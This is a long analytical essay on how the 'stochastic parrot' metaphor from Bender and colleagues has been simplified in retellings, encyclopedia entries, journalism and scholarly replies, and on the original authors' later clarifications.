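Many retellings say that language models repeat their training data. The subheading of Zimmer's column says "stochastic parrot" suggests computer programs "are just mimicking whatever they see". Actuaries Digital asks whether ChatGPT is a toy that "simply regurgitates our own biased thoughts and prejudices", and says the model answers a question by looking at past data to see how other people would have answered.

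A language model on its own doesn't look anything up when it answers. It can reproduce passages from its training data, and some assistants can also search the web, but it doesn't normally write sentences either way. Someone who wrongly imagines a search through old answers will expect the model to fail on any question nobody has asked before, and may be impressed or suspicious when it succeeds.

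The paper's original wording could be misread as saying that language models repeat their training text verbatim. Bender and colleagues didn't say how long the stitched-together sequences were, and parrots are best known for repeating what they hear. The word "stochastic" was meant to prevent this reading. In an interview she gave with her colleagues, Bender explains that it means the system is "parroting things back, but not verbatim", although she adds that many people don't know the word. The retellings kept only the verbatim reading, and most people who heard them had no way to know that the paper could be read differently.

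### An argument about meaning becomes an explanation of errors

Bender and colleagues write in their introduction that "stochastic parrot" has become shorthand for problems with language models' accuracy. Weil makes the same connection, calling the models "great at mimicry and bad at facts" and attributing this to their lack of contact with the world.

Bender and Koller's argument treats accuracy and meaning as separate. The octopus in their thought experiment could send many true sentences about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is, and a person who understands English perfectly can say false things about Burundi. But Bender and Koller encouraged readers to connect the two by predicting that text-only models would fail at sums and practical advice, and by explaining GPT-2's failures as a lack of understanding.

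The change matters because it makes the claim easier to refute. If "stochastic parrot" means a system that often gets facts wrong, every improvement in accuracy is evidence against the label. Better scores on factual questions are at most indirect evidence against the original claim that the system's words have no link to what they are about.

### Costs, data and harms drop out

The 2021 paper is mostly about costs, training data and harms, but none of these topics are in the definitions of "stochastic parrot" in The Daily Omnivore or Wiktionary.

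A dictionary entry only has to explain the phrase, so it can fairly leave out the paper's carbon figures. Longer accounts often include the paper's other arguments. Weil lists bias, undocumented data and harm to the climate, and she quotes the paper's warning about applications that imitate humans. The omission becomes a distortion only when someone treats an objection to the phrase as an answer to the paper. Showing that GPT-4 understands chess, for example, would not address the paper's concerns about undocumented training data or the effects of climate change on people in the Maldives.

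### The opening sentence of Wikipedia's article

The opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the phrase "stochastic parrot" has changed several times. In 2023 it described a stochastic parrot as a large language model that is "good at generating convincing language, but does not actually understand the meaning" of what it processes. A Daily Omnivore post from July of that year preserves this wording.

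By early July 2025, the opening of Wikipedia's *Stochastic parrot* had changed to call the term "a disparaging metaphor" that "frames large language models as systems that statistically mimic text without real understanding", and the next sentence said that later research had challenged it. In March 2026, the opening no longer used the word "disparaging" but noted separately that the term "carries a negative connotation". The challenges had moved further down the article.

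| Question | The 2021 passage | Wikipedia in 2023 | Wikipedia in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Language models of any size | Large language models | Large language models |
| Under what condition? | Trained to predict text | None | None |
| In what sense of the key words? | No reference to meaning, which involves a speaker's intent | "Actually understand", undefined | "Real understanding", undefined |
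| How strongly? | A flat statement | A flat statement | A view that belongs to Bender and colleagues |
| To support what conclusion? | Readers shouldn't assume that someone means what the text says | None, since it is a definition | The metaphor belittles the models, and researchers have challenged it |

The 2023 sentence is no stronger than the original, because Bender and colleagues also wrote flatly that language models don't understand language. But it dropped the original's condition and its specific sense of "meaning". It also put a contested claim in a definition, which encyclopedia readers expect to be uncontroversial. That was roughly the complaint on the talk page, and the later verb "frames" addresses it by presenting the claim as somebody's view.

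The word "disparaging" was a new problem. To support the sentence, the 2025 version cited the paper itself and Zimmer's column, in which Bender noted that people had taken the phrase as an insult to the machines. Wikipedia's editors turned her remark about how some people took the phrase into a description of what she and her co-authors had introduced. Wiktionary similarly labels the term "derogatory", though its note on the origin says that Bender coined it as a reminder of the models' limitations. A dictionary is right to record how people use a term now, but a reader could easily infer that the paper was only meant to insult the models.

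BERT's best score on the argument test in Niven and Kao's experiment was 77%, but further down the article, Wikipedia says that hint words such as "not" allowed BERT "near-perfect scores". It adds that the scores became random when researchers removed the hints. The March 2026 version still included the claim. The inflated score makes the sceptics' evidence look stronger than it was, even though the article's opening had until recently called their metaphor disparaging.

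### Tyler Austin Harper in The Atlantic

Tyler Austin Harper makes a much stronger claim in The Atlantic's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (2025). In its most quoted passage, he says that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and calls them "impressive probability gadgets" that write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The passage doesn't cite either paper, so Harper may not have been summarising them, but a reader who knows the slogans would take it for the same argument.

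Harper is writing about all large language models, and by writing "will not" he includes ones that nobody has built yet. He sets no condition on how they are trained, saying only that they "have been fed nearly the entire internet". That describes only the training of a base model. By June 2025 the leading assistants also had extensive post-training and could take in images.

His key word is "understand", which he puts in quotation marks but doesn't define. In the next sentence he says that the models aren't smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense of the word". Many people who think that language models understand a good deal could agree that the models aren't smart in a "recognizably human" sense, because the models' abilities are so unlike a person's. They would reject the claim that the models aren't smart in any "meaningful" sense, and he doesn't explain what such a sense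 would be.

"Do not, cannot, and will not" combines three claims. "Do not" is in the 2021 paper's introduction. "Cannot" is in Bender and Koller's paper, but only for systems trained purely on string prediction. Neither paper supports "will not", and Bender and Koller explicitly allowed that large language models might become components of a system that does understand. They also don't support "anything at all", given what they concede about BERT.

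Harper's purpose is closer to the original than his wording is. He wants to protect people from technology executives who claim these systems have human intelligence or feelings. Bender and colleagues also worried about readers who imagine a mind behind the text. He could have given the same warning without the sweeping claim, for example by saying that a chatbot's fluency is no evidence that it cares about its user.

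The contrast between thinking and guessing is the weakest part of Harper's passage. It assumes that a system can't do both, but a doctor who estimates the chance of a disease is making a statistically informed guess by thinking. The blogger jsr6720 quotes the passage approvingly in *ai and the man behind the curtain*, calling it "an oversimplification" to describe the models as statistically chained words but saying that the description gets quickly to "the heart of the matter". A reader who accepts the slogan as a rough guide will find it hard to say when it stops being a good one. Kelsey Piper is much less friendly to the passage, which is one of the main targets of her column in The Argument.

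### How common the changes are

Bender and colleagues put the number of works citing the 2021 paper at over 8,000. That total shows the paper's influence, but a work that cites it on the carbon emissions from training counts the same as one that cites it to support the claim that models understand nothing. Nobody appears to have counted how people cite it, so the share of citations that drop the conditions is unknown. The share is also unknown for uses of the slogans in journalism and everyday speech, where nobody can count even the total.

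The cases above are not a random sample, because retellings with a striking title or a quotable sentence attract more attention than careful ones and are easier to find. Some of them are also careful in places. O'Toole quotes the definition in full, for instance, and Weil gives both sides of the dispute about meaning. Wührl and colleagues found that reports of scientific findings are often more general than the papers, so this has probably happened many times here, but their figures can't be applied to an argument about language.

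### A parallel case: the paperclip maximiser

An example used by people worried about AI lost its conditions in much the same way. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips and that turned the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. He used it to illustrate that a system could be far more capable than any human without sharing human values, so its designers would have to choose its goals with great care.

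The short version of Bostrom's paperclip argument is that an AI asked to make paperclips will destroy the world. This leaves out that the system is superintelligent and that making paperclips is its top goal, not just a task it was given. It also turns a possibility into a prediction. Critics can then reply that nobody would put such a machine in charge of a factory, or that ordinary software follows instructions without taking over anything. Both are reasonable replies to the short version, but to answer Bostrom, critics would have to show that a superintelligence would share human values, or that its designers could reliably give it the goals they intended.

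## What the paper's authors said later

Two of the 2021 paper's four authors wrote blog posts in 2026 about how people use their phrase. Margaret Mitchell published "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" in March, and Emily Bender published "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" in May. Bender's public list of articles and interviews, *Media*, also includes an IEEE Spectrum interview from 30 June headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'". Much of what the two posts say is already in the 2021 paper, but some of it is harder to reconcile with the paper, or with what Bender said in lectures and interviews in the years between.

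### What the phrase was meant to do

In an interview that she and colleagues recorded in October 2024 and published in 2025, Bender says that "stochastic parrots" was meant "to make vivid" that language models produce "fake language", which has the form of language without the meaning. She applies this to models running "in the mode where they are text synthesis machines", not to a model that is only one part of transcription software, where the information comes from whoever was speaking. Her account fits the narrower use of the phrase in the 2021 paper's conclusion better than it fits the definition in section 6.

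Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, which later made it famous, because they doubted that people would want to do much with synthetic text. They didn't foresee the enthusiasm for ChatGPT. She says they also missed the taking of writers' and artists' work for training and the exploitation of the workers who label data.

Her one regret about the wording is that it brings to mind the bird, not just the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. Real parrots, she says, "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". But she admits that the authors invited the comparison by putting a parrot emoji in the title.

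### Bender's clarifications, compared with the 2021 text

Bender wrote in a May 2026 post that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is not about "AI". The paper supports her, since it defines its subject as systems trained on string prediction. She has been consistent about this. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, slides for a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender (2024) points out that ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, "aren't the same thing". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

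She also objects to the word "just", which isn't in the 2021 definition, but she has used it herself. In the interview with Bender and colleagues, she says that a model's text may seem to come from someone accountable when "it's actually just haphazardly stitching words together from this training data". She adds that a model is "always just working with" what is a likely next word. She was speaking aloud, but she and the interviewers edited the transcript and agreed on the final text. In the first remark, she is mainly warning that nobody is accountable for the text, and "just" is reasonable there. Still, a reader who concluded that a language model is just a stochastic parrot would have understood her correctly.

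She also says the phrase is not an insult. In 2024 she explained that saying a language model has no inner life is "just a description", but that saying the same of people is dehumanising. She was thinking of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who once tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she answers that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. That answers Altman's joke well, but it is a claim about people, so it can't show what a model lacks. Even if a model has no feelings to insult, people can still underrate it, and the 2021 sentence was at least meant to lower readers' opinion of the output.

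Bender also says that "stochastic parrot" is neither an argument nor a hypothesis. That is true of the phrase, which is a metaphor, but not of the paper as a whole. Section 5 makes the empirical claim that no actual language understanding takes place when systems built on language models are tested for it, and says this "can be shown" by altering the test data. If BERT had kept its score of 77% after Niven and Kao balanced the word "not" across the answers, the paper would have lacked its best evidence.

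Bender and colleagues make a similar claim in the introduction, where they write that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This could be a prediction that models will fail at some tasks because those tasks require more than form. It could also be a truism, if we take any success by a model trained on form as proof that form was enough. New results could refute only the prediction, and they don't specify in the introduction which tasks would require more than form. A critic who cites better test scores against one of these sentences, rather than against the parrot metaphor, has therefore not misunderstood the paper.

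Bender says a model's ability to write something new doesn't refute the phrase either. This fits the 2021 definition, because a system that combines pieces of language by probability will often produce combinations nobody has written before. The definition sets no minimum size for the pieces, so no output could refute the claim that the system combines them. The dispute is therefore about whether the model works without reference to meaning, rather than whether its output is new.

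In her last clarification, she concedes a thin kind of understanding to models trained on images together with text. She and Koller had already written in 2020 that photographs might make a difference. In the 2024 interview she also warned that people will overestimate "whatever mapping between text and image is truly in the model", which allows that there may be one.

The concession covers many systems, because the leading assistants of 2026 take in images. Experiments would have to show whether their training gives them what Bender and Koller's definition requires. But anyone who now cites Bender for the view that today's assistants understand nothing overstates her claim.

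Bender has not changed her view on communicative intent. In a February interview, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models only manipulate form and that readers reflexively look for what an author was trying to convey. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that readers imagine a mind behind the text that doesn't exist. The newspaper's introduction restates this as a claim that the system understands nothing of what it says, but her quoted answers are about the absence of a mind.

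She also tells El Español that chatbots sound human because companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said in 2021 that a model's text couldn't be grounded in intent because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". That reason is weaker for assistants than it was for GPT-3, since someone who writes a sample answer for a chatbot has a reader in mind. This doesn't prove that the model has intentions, because it still receives only the written answer.

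### Mitchell's distinction between a model and a system

Mitchell's post applies "stochastic parrot" to a language model, not to the larger AI system that contains it. A chat assistant may combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator, filters and stored notes about the user. If the assistant passes a multiplication to the calculator and copies out the result, the language model's probabilities only partly explain the answer.

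The 2021 paper makes the same distinction. Bender and colleagues note that some of the earliest language models were components of speech recognition and translation systems, and in footnote 22 they discuss larger systems that steer what a model writes. But they do not exempt such systems from their argument. In Section 5 they deny understanding to "LM-driven approaches", which in practice meant BERT with further training for a particular test. Mitchell's later position is easier to defend than the paper's, but it is a revision of the original argument.

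*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says Mitchell also gives a new reason for using the phrase, which is to keep people out of "anthropomorphic traps" where they treat AI as human. The post calls this a real problem but says the phrase probably didn't have that purpose originally, because the paper discusses the danger in the paragraph after the definition.

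That reading is too strict, because Mitchell is repeating one of the paper's main reasons for the phrase. The definition begins "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output", and the paragraphs before it explain why readers see a mind in GPT-3's text. Bender and colleagues also warn in their introduction about people's tendency "to impute meaning where there is none".

### Where the co-authors differ

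Bender has used the phrase for whole products. In the 2024 interview with her and colleagues, she calls Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, "a stochastic parrot thing". When she warned students in the Harvey Mudd lecture against seeking answers from a stochastic parrot, she was talking about chatbots, including ChatGPT's search feature. By Mitchell's distinction, a stochastic parrot is only one part of each of these products.

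The difference affects what counts as an improvement. As Mitchell uses the term, developers could build a better system around a language model without changing the model itself. In her slides, Bender rejects one such attempt, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. She compares the result to papier-mâché, which is still papier-mâché even if it is made from good data.

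Her comparison is apt as a point about whether anyone means the words, since a language model still writes them, but it is less apt for accuracy, because a model given the right train timetable is more likely to state the right departure time than one without it. Bender made these remarks in 2024, and her May 2026 post confines the phrase to language models, so she and Mitchell may now agree more than the lecture suggests.

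Timnit Gebru's criticism is mostly about money and power. In a November 2026 interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she complains of having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks billionaires promote both the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse to argue that they should be the ones in control. Her criticism is closer to the 2021 paper's sections on who pays for large models than to its definition of a parrot. It is compatible with either Bender's or Mitchell's use of the phrase.

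According to Bender, Gebru calls large language models "everything machines" because companies offer them for every purpose and nobody can test a system on everything. Bender contrasts them with machine translation, which she considers reasonably well defined and testable on the languages and documents people care about. So neither author opposes every use of a language model.

### "Just by chance" and "souped-up autocomplete"

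On a slide for her talk at Harvey Mudd on 12 November 2024, Bender wrote of chatbots, "When the output is correct, this is just by chance". She added aloud, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives a random stock reply to any yes-or-no question. She had said nearly the same in the interview three weeks earlier.

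"By chance" can mean that a system isn't designed to give true answers, even if it often does, or that it is right no more often than a random guess. The context favours the first meaning. The slide is part of an argument that chatbots are a bad replacement for search engines, and Bender goes on to say that a chatbot with 95% accuracy may well be more dangerous than one with 50% accuracy, presumably because people would stop checking it. She argues that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to get information, because users would no longer refine their questions or compare sources.

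That argument doesn't need chatbots to be inaccurate, so comparing them to a Magic 8 ball only confuses it. Unlike the toy's answers, a language model's answers are connected with the facts, because people write down many true things and the model learns which words they write. A thermometer isn't trying to tell the truth either, but it doesn't show the right temperature by chance. Bender also says in the same slides that developers design chatbots to produce text "likely to get high scores from human raters". If raters prefer correct answers even slightly, this design makes correct answers more likely.

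"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) warns that a model's fluency can hide errors, as in the mistranslated greeting that led to an arrest, and that nobody may be accountable for those errors. Both warnings can hold even if a model is usually right, and the paper doesn't say that correct output is correct by chance.

Another slide says that "the only thing an LLM 'learns'" is which sequence of letters and punctuation is likely to come next. But in the interview, Bender says that a language model's internal representations of words reflect grammar and some word meaning, so that "dog" and "cat" are similar partly because people talk about both as domesticated animals. The two statements are consistent if the model learns that similarity only from the words that appear around them. Still, a student who saw only the slide might not realize that Bender thinks the representations reflect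 any word meaning.

The next slide quotes the 2021 definition but leaves out the words about "probabilistic information", which are what "stochastic" refers to. One of the definition's authors therefore dropped part of it, as others did.

In May 2025, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a polemic against AI marketing for general readers, in which they call the technology "souped-up autocomplete". Its opening pages, as El País quotes them, describe AI as a con that people are selling to line their own pockets. When a salesman promises a thinking machine, the comparison with autocomplete is a fair reminder of how the product writes. But it leaves out meaning, intent and training on text alone, the ideas that gave the original argument its content. "Just autocomplete" also doesn't come only from people who misread Bender, because she has helped to popularise something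 very close to it.

### Whether the clarifications are a retreat

The charge of retreat is that the authors made a bold claim about what language models can't do and then, once the models improved, said it had only ever been a metaphor about a bare language model. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes a related complaint, calling the phrase a set of "undead arguments" that people keep using after others have refuted specific versions, partly because nobody agreed on what the claim was.

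The best answer to the charge of retreat is that most of the conditions were published before the criticism. In 2020, Bender and Koller limited their argument to models trained on string prediction and left open the possibility that models also trained on images could learn some meaning. The 2021 paper defined language models the same way and treated the larger systems that use them as separate. Its objections to undocumented data and unequally distributed harms did not depend on the models being useless.

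This answer doesn't explain how a paper that said the absence of understanding "can be shown" by experiment could contain no hypothesis about understanding. It also doesn't account for the Magic 8 ball lecture, in which Bender went well beyond the conditions, though they had been in print for years. The 2026 clarifications pull back from the lecture's claims and mostly return to what the papers said.

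In January 2026, Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even the most flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence "does not make a system 'intelligent'". Failures can still be informative on this view, since good performance might be necessary for understanding without being sufficient. But then the evidence in section 5 applies only to systems that fail. If a later system passes the corrected tests, the claim that it doesn't understand has to rest on Bender and Koller's argument about form, which doesn't depend on test scores.

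### Salvaggio's "stochastic flocks"

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, has defended the 2021 paper for years but has doubts about the phrase "stochastic parrots." He coined "stochastic flocks" for systems in which several language models direct and check one another, as when one copy of Anthropic's Claude supervises others that write code. He thought combining models this way makes their problems worse, because errors compound, it becomes less clear who is accountable, and the system uses more resources.

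*On Flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, explains why its writer is stepping back from comparing AI agents to parrots. When he defended the comparison to a room of AI agent designers in San Francisco, he found that people often stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". Mitchell's post also made him wonder whether the metaphor should extend to agents at all.

Bender replied in public that the phrase had become a shibboleth, and that this was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed that much of the hostility was irrational and said it was no accident that a paper by women was the target. Bender later asked him what he thought the models could do that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said they couldn't. He answered that they can generate text, code or images, which sometimes give people what they asked for. He added that serious critics don't need to deny this, because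 they never based their case on the technology being useless. This describes most of the 2021 paper well, though it fits the Harvey Mudd lecture poorly.

He also has a small disagreement with the definition. In some fields, including media studies, text has meaning if readers can interpret it, so he hesitates over "without any reference to meaning" and tells audiences that the text does have meaning. Bender could accept this, since she also thinks readers supply the meaning. But the two can easily seem to contradict each other, even though they agree about the machines.

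In October 2026, Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage in section 6 sentence by sentence. He suggests that a model's text might be grounded in a model of "its own" closed world, built from how people write rather than how things are. He finds it hardest to accept that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry uses human ratings to fit the output to an imagined reader. His own short version of the phrase, which doesn't mention understanding, is "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability".

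## Replies that answer the slogan

Four replies to "stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete" are common: that people are parrots too, that the model wrote something new, that the latest model passed a hard test, and that assistants are no longer mere predictors. Each is a good answer to a claim someone has made about language models. But people usually use them against the short phrases, so the replies often don't address Bender and Koller's argument about text or the 2021 paper's claims about intent and accountability.

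### People are parrots too

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of this reply on 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender objected, telling Weil that people are so eager to see intelligence in the models that they use themselves as the standard and then "devalue that to match what the language model can do".

Taken literally, Altman's joke that we are all parrots means he agrees with Bender and her co-authors that language models are parrots and disputes only the contrast with people. That contrast is hard to give up, because the 2021 definition says a parrot produces language without reference to meaning. If people were parrots in that sense, someone who says "shut the window" would not be talking about a window.

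A better argument starts from the opposite premise, that people do understand language. If people also learn largely by picking up patterns, then learning from patterns can't rule out understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make this their first reply to the parrot argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and it is much like Scott Alexander's comparison with the brain. The reply works only if people are not parrots, so anyone who uses it has to reject Altman's version.

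This argument refutes the inference from "trained to predict" to "cannot understand", but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's objection. They objected to learning from text alone, not to learning from patterns as such. A child learning to talk also has access to the people and things being talked about, while a language model has only the text.

Bender's own answer to the comparison is mostly moral. In her lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2025), she raises the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and follows it with definitions of dehumanisation, which include failing to perceive another human as fully human. She also criticises the "computational metaphor", the idea that the brain is a computer and the computer a brain. She quotes two critics who say it grants the mind too little complexity and the computer too much wisdom.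 According to Weil, Bender won't talk with people who refuse to treat her humanity as an axiom.

That is a reasonable rule, because people shouldn't have to prove that they mean what they say before others will listen. But an insulting argument can still be sound, so a charge of dehumanisation can't establish what a language model lacks. The charge also doesn't apply to the better argument, which takes human understanding for granted.

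Bender makes a similar objection to a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which drew on Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for people to develop concepts. She says the analogy dehumanises Deafblind people by likening them to something that is not human. A simpler reply is that Keller could touch things while her teacher spelled words into her hand. Her life is good evidence that a person can learn language without sight or hearing, but not that text alone is enough.

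### New sentences and hard tests

If a model writes something new, that disproves the claim that language models only copy. That claim is common in retellings but isn't in the 2021 definition. Producing new text is also easy, since a program that picks words at random from a dictionary can do it.

The reply is more interesting when the new text also has to be right. Kelsey Piper gives an example in her column for The Argument. She was using Anthropic's Claude to change a video game's code when the game crashed. She told Claude that a screenshot of the error message was on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message and changed the code so that the game worked. Probably no one had published a fix for that particular set of changes, so this is hard to explain if language models can only repeat what they have seen.

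Pointing out that models pass hard tests is a weaker response to the 2021 paper than people tend to assume, because Bender and colleagues were writing about models that had already set records. They asked whether researchers learn anything of value when a model handles form well enough to "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding", and another record doesn't answer that question.

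But test results do count against particular forecasts, such as Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic. They also count against anyone who cites a model's failures as proof that it doesn't understand, since that person has already accepted tests as evidence. The claim that a model must have cheated is a guess unless an experiment supports it. Niven and Kao supported it for BERT by rebalancing the test and finding that the score collapsed.

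### Kelsey Piper against "word guessing"

Piper argues that assistants are no longer mere predictors. She criticizes Tyler Austin Harper's article in The Atlantic, particularly his statement that language models write by guessing which word is likely to come next. She bases her argument first on how developers train assistants and then on what assistants can do.

For the first argument, Piper installed the base version of GPT-2. She asked it about the president in 1880 and got a garbled answer, then repeated the question and added "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a document and continued it with a story about a Mrs Taylor who buried a question among some old papers. Claude wrote a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, and criticised its own metre when she asked. Piper says that a base model can't refuse an offensive request either, because it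 doesn't treat the request as an instruction.

Piper's examples clearly show that continuing a text differs from following an instruction, but they don't establish how much of the difference comes from post-training. Claude is far larger than GPT-2 and learned from far more text, so it would be fairer to compare a large base model with the assistant built from it. Piper still concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the work done after next-token training.

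One reader objects in the comments that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader argues that further training only shifts the predictions, and that almost all of an assistant's information is already in its base model.

The reader is right about the form of the output. The reader's claim about information is also plausible, because a good base model can answer many questions if the prompt makes an answer likely. But Piper is right that a model can have information without using it to answer. A base model could contain the name of the president in 1880 and still write about Mrs Taylor. The reader also uses "predictions" for both base models and assistants, although an assistant's probabilities no longer forecast what some document will contain.

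One of Piper's arguments fails because how likely a token is depends on everything before it. She points out that assistants can write deliberately surprising text on request, and asks how they could do so if they can only produce the likeliest next token. But after a request for a surprising sentence, a surprising sentence is likely. A good base model could do much the same if it had to continue a web page headed "Ten sentences nobody has ever written".

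Her charge of "highbrow misinformation" is stronger. Joseph Heath coined the term for claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers. He says the accurate claim is often buried in the text and framed so that most readers will misinterpret it. Piper's headline makes the same charge, that something "technically true" has become "actually misleading". Later in the column, though, she says Harper's description is simply false of systems like ChatGPT.

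She would have done better to rely on the first charge, because it doesn't depend on who is right about tokens. Even if the reader is right that every assistant is a next-token predictor, a person who knew only that about Claude would probably guess, wrongly, that it couldn't repair a video game.

Piper proposes instead describing assistants as machines that interpret text and find the response their creators would most approve of. She calls this far more accurate, and it is, as an account of post-training. But like the slogan, it describes what training rewards, and a network could get that reward in many different ways.

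Her second argument is that Claude can do hard tasks. Besides the video game, she mentions that Claude found and installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes. She says it can weigh many constraints, work for long periods without supervision, and notice its own mistakes. This is good evidence against Harper's statement that language models aren't smart in any "recognizably human sense". She adds that some people will define intelligence so that it requires consciousness, and fairly asks why they would then bring up token prediction at all. The question doesn't apply to Bender and Koller, because they define meaning in terms of communicative intent, without reference to consciousness.

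Her readers dispute this argument too. The one who objected about tokens asks where the flood of new software is if AI is so good at writing it, and another asks whether Piper would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights. These are sensible questions about how useful and reliable the models were in early 2026, but they have nothing to do with whether a model predicts tokens. People often switch between the two subjects without noticing, since "just autocomplete" can be a criticism of how a model works or of its performance.

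The reader who objected about tokens also says that AI companies put a lot of resources into making customers feel they are talking to a mind, and that this is partly why the companies hide the text that surrounds a customer's question. This remark is closer to the 2021 paper than anything else in the exchange, because Bender and colleagues feared this kind of confusion. Piper could accept the remark and still be right about Harper.

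### How two scholarly replies restate the argument

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They say the "core claim" of the stochastic parrots argument is that language models "are trained solely to predict the next word in a sequence", without truly comprehending what they write. They add that the argument's supporters often point to the models' fluent nonsense and contradictions.

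The paper says only part of this. Bender and colleagues define language models by their training on prediction and deny that the models understand. But they give different reasons, mainly that the training data consists only of form and "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Their main example is a long, orderly answer from GPT-3 about the Wagner group rather than nonsense, and they use it to warn that text can seem coherent even when no person wrote it. Goldstein and Levinstein are replying to a claim closer to "just autocomplete".

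Some of their replies apply to the 2021 paper anyway. They argue that representing the world could be a good way to predict text, since a model with some grasp of physics would be better at predicting a physics textbook. They also cite experiments that found structured representations inside networks. Both points bear on the paper's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world. Another reply is that language models have picked up abilities nobody trained them for, such as learning a task from a few examples. That is less of a problem for Bender and colleagues, who mention such learning in their history of the field, although they describe it as a kind of retraining.

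Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the octopus in a separate section on whether a model needs senses. Some philosophers hold that a state of mind can represent cats only if cats cause it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the network, so the causal chain is just longer. They also think that representation doesn't always need a direct cause. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. They say they have no strong judgement about what the octopus itself can represent.

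These are real answers to Bender and Koller's argument about meaning. A reader who looked only at the pages headed "Stochastic Parrots" would miss them and might think the phrase had never rested on such an argument.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not refute two of the 2021 claims. In a footnote, they set aside the question of whether a model's words mean anything, which is largely what the 2021 passage is about. They compare it to a man who has beliefs and desires but reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. They also call the evidence about intentions inconclusive, so they haven't refuted the claim that there is no communicative intent behind a model's text. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Piper's advice to predict Claude's behaviour as one would predict that of a smart, motivated person fits this theory well.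 But Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to credit the model with a stable goal.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that Bender and colleagues were right about early language models, but that the "stochastic parrot" metaphor no longer fits because of reasoning models. Developers train these models on worked solutions, then reward them for steps or answers that people prefer or a program can verify. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, can notice errors in them, and uses them to make further progress. Kempt and Lavie say that, unlike a parrot, it gains information from its own utterances.

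Some replies cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they may write intermediate steps than if they have to answer at once. This is a good reason not to treat writing one token after another as merely a weakness. But the result is about what a network can compute, and it would hold even if the tokens meant nothing to the network.

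Kempt and Lavie say the metaphor suggests that language models "utter sentences by chance" and without any appreciation of context. In the 2021 definition, a model combines forms according to probabilities, which is not the same as combining them by chance. Bender and colleagues also say that transformers use far more context than earlier models, which typically used five words or fewer. But the definition also includes the word "haphazardly", which encourages Kempt and Lavie's reading, and Bender later said that when chatbots' answers are correct, they are correct "just by chance".

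Their best objection is that the phrase ranks a model's speech below a person's. They argue that even if the two are fundamentally different, the model's needn't be fundamentally worse. They still accept much of what the phrase originally meant. They write that reasoning models don't "understand" or "know" in the demanding sense philosophers have in mind, and that they lack grounding and common sense. A reader could agree with all of this, stop using the phrase, and still think that Bender and Koller were right about text.

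### The Parrots vs. Sparks debate

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The question, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), was "Do LLMs really understand, or are they just mimicking training data?" That wording leaves out the view in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that a language model writes new text without understanding it.

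Bender mostly repeated the original argument that people rely on context and cues from the speaker as well as on words, while a language model trains only on the form of the words. On this view, the sense we find in a chatbot's output comes from our own interpretation. She didn't adapt the argument to the images and human ratings that developers were also using by then. She added that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to verify it must not be hidden.

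The point about hidden data is good, because a model might have trained on the answers to a test. But a demand for evidence only supports the conclusion that nobody has shown language models understand. Bender was there to argue the stronger claim that they don't.

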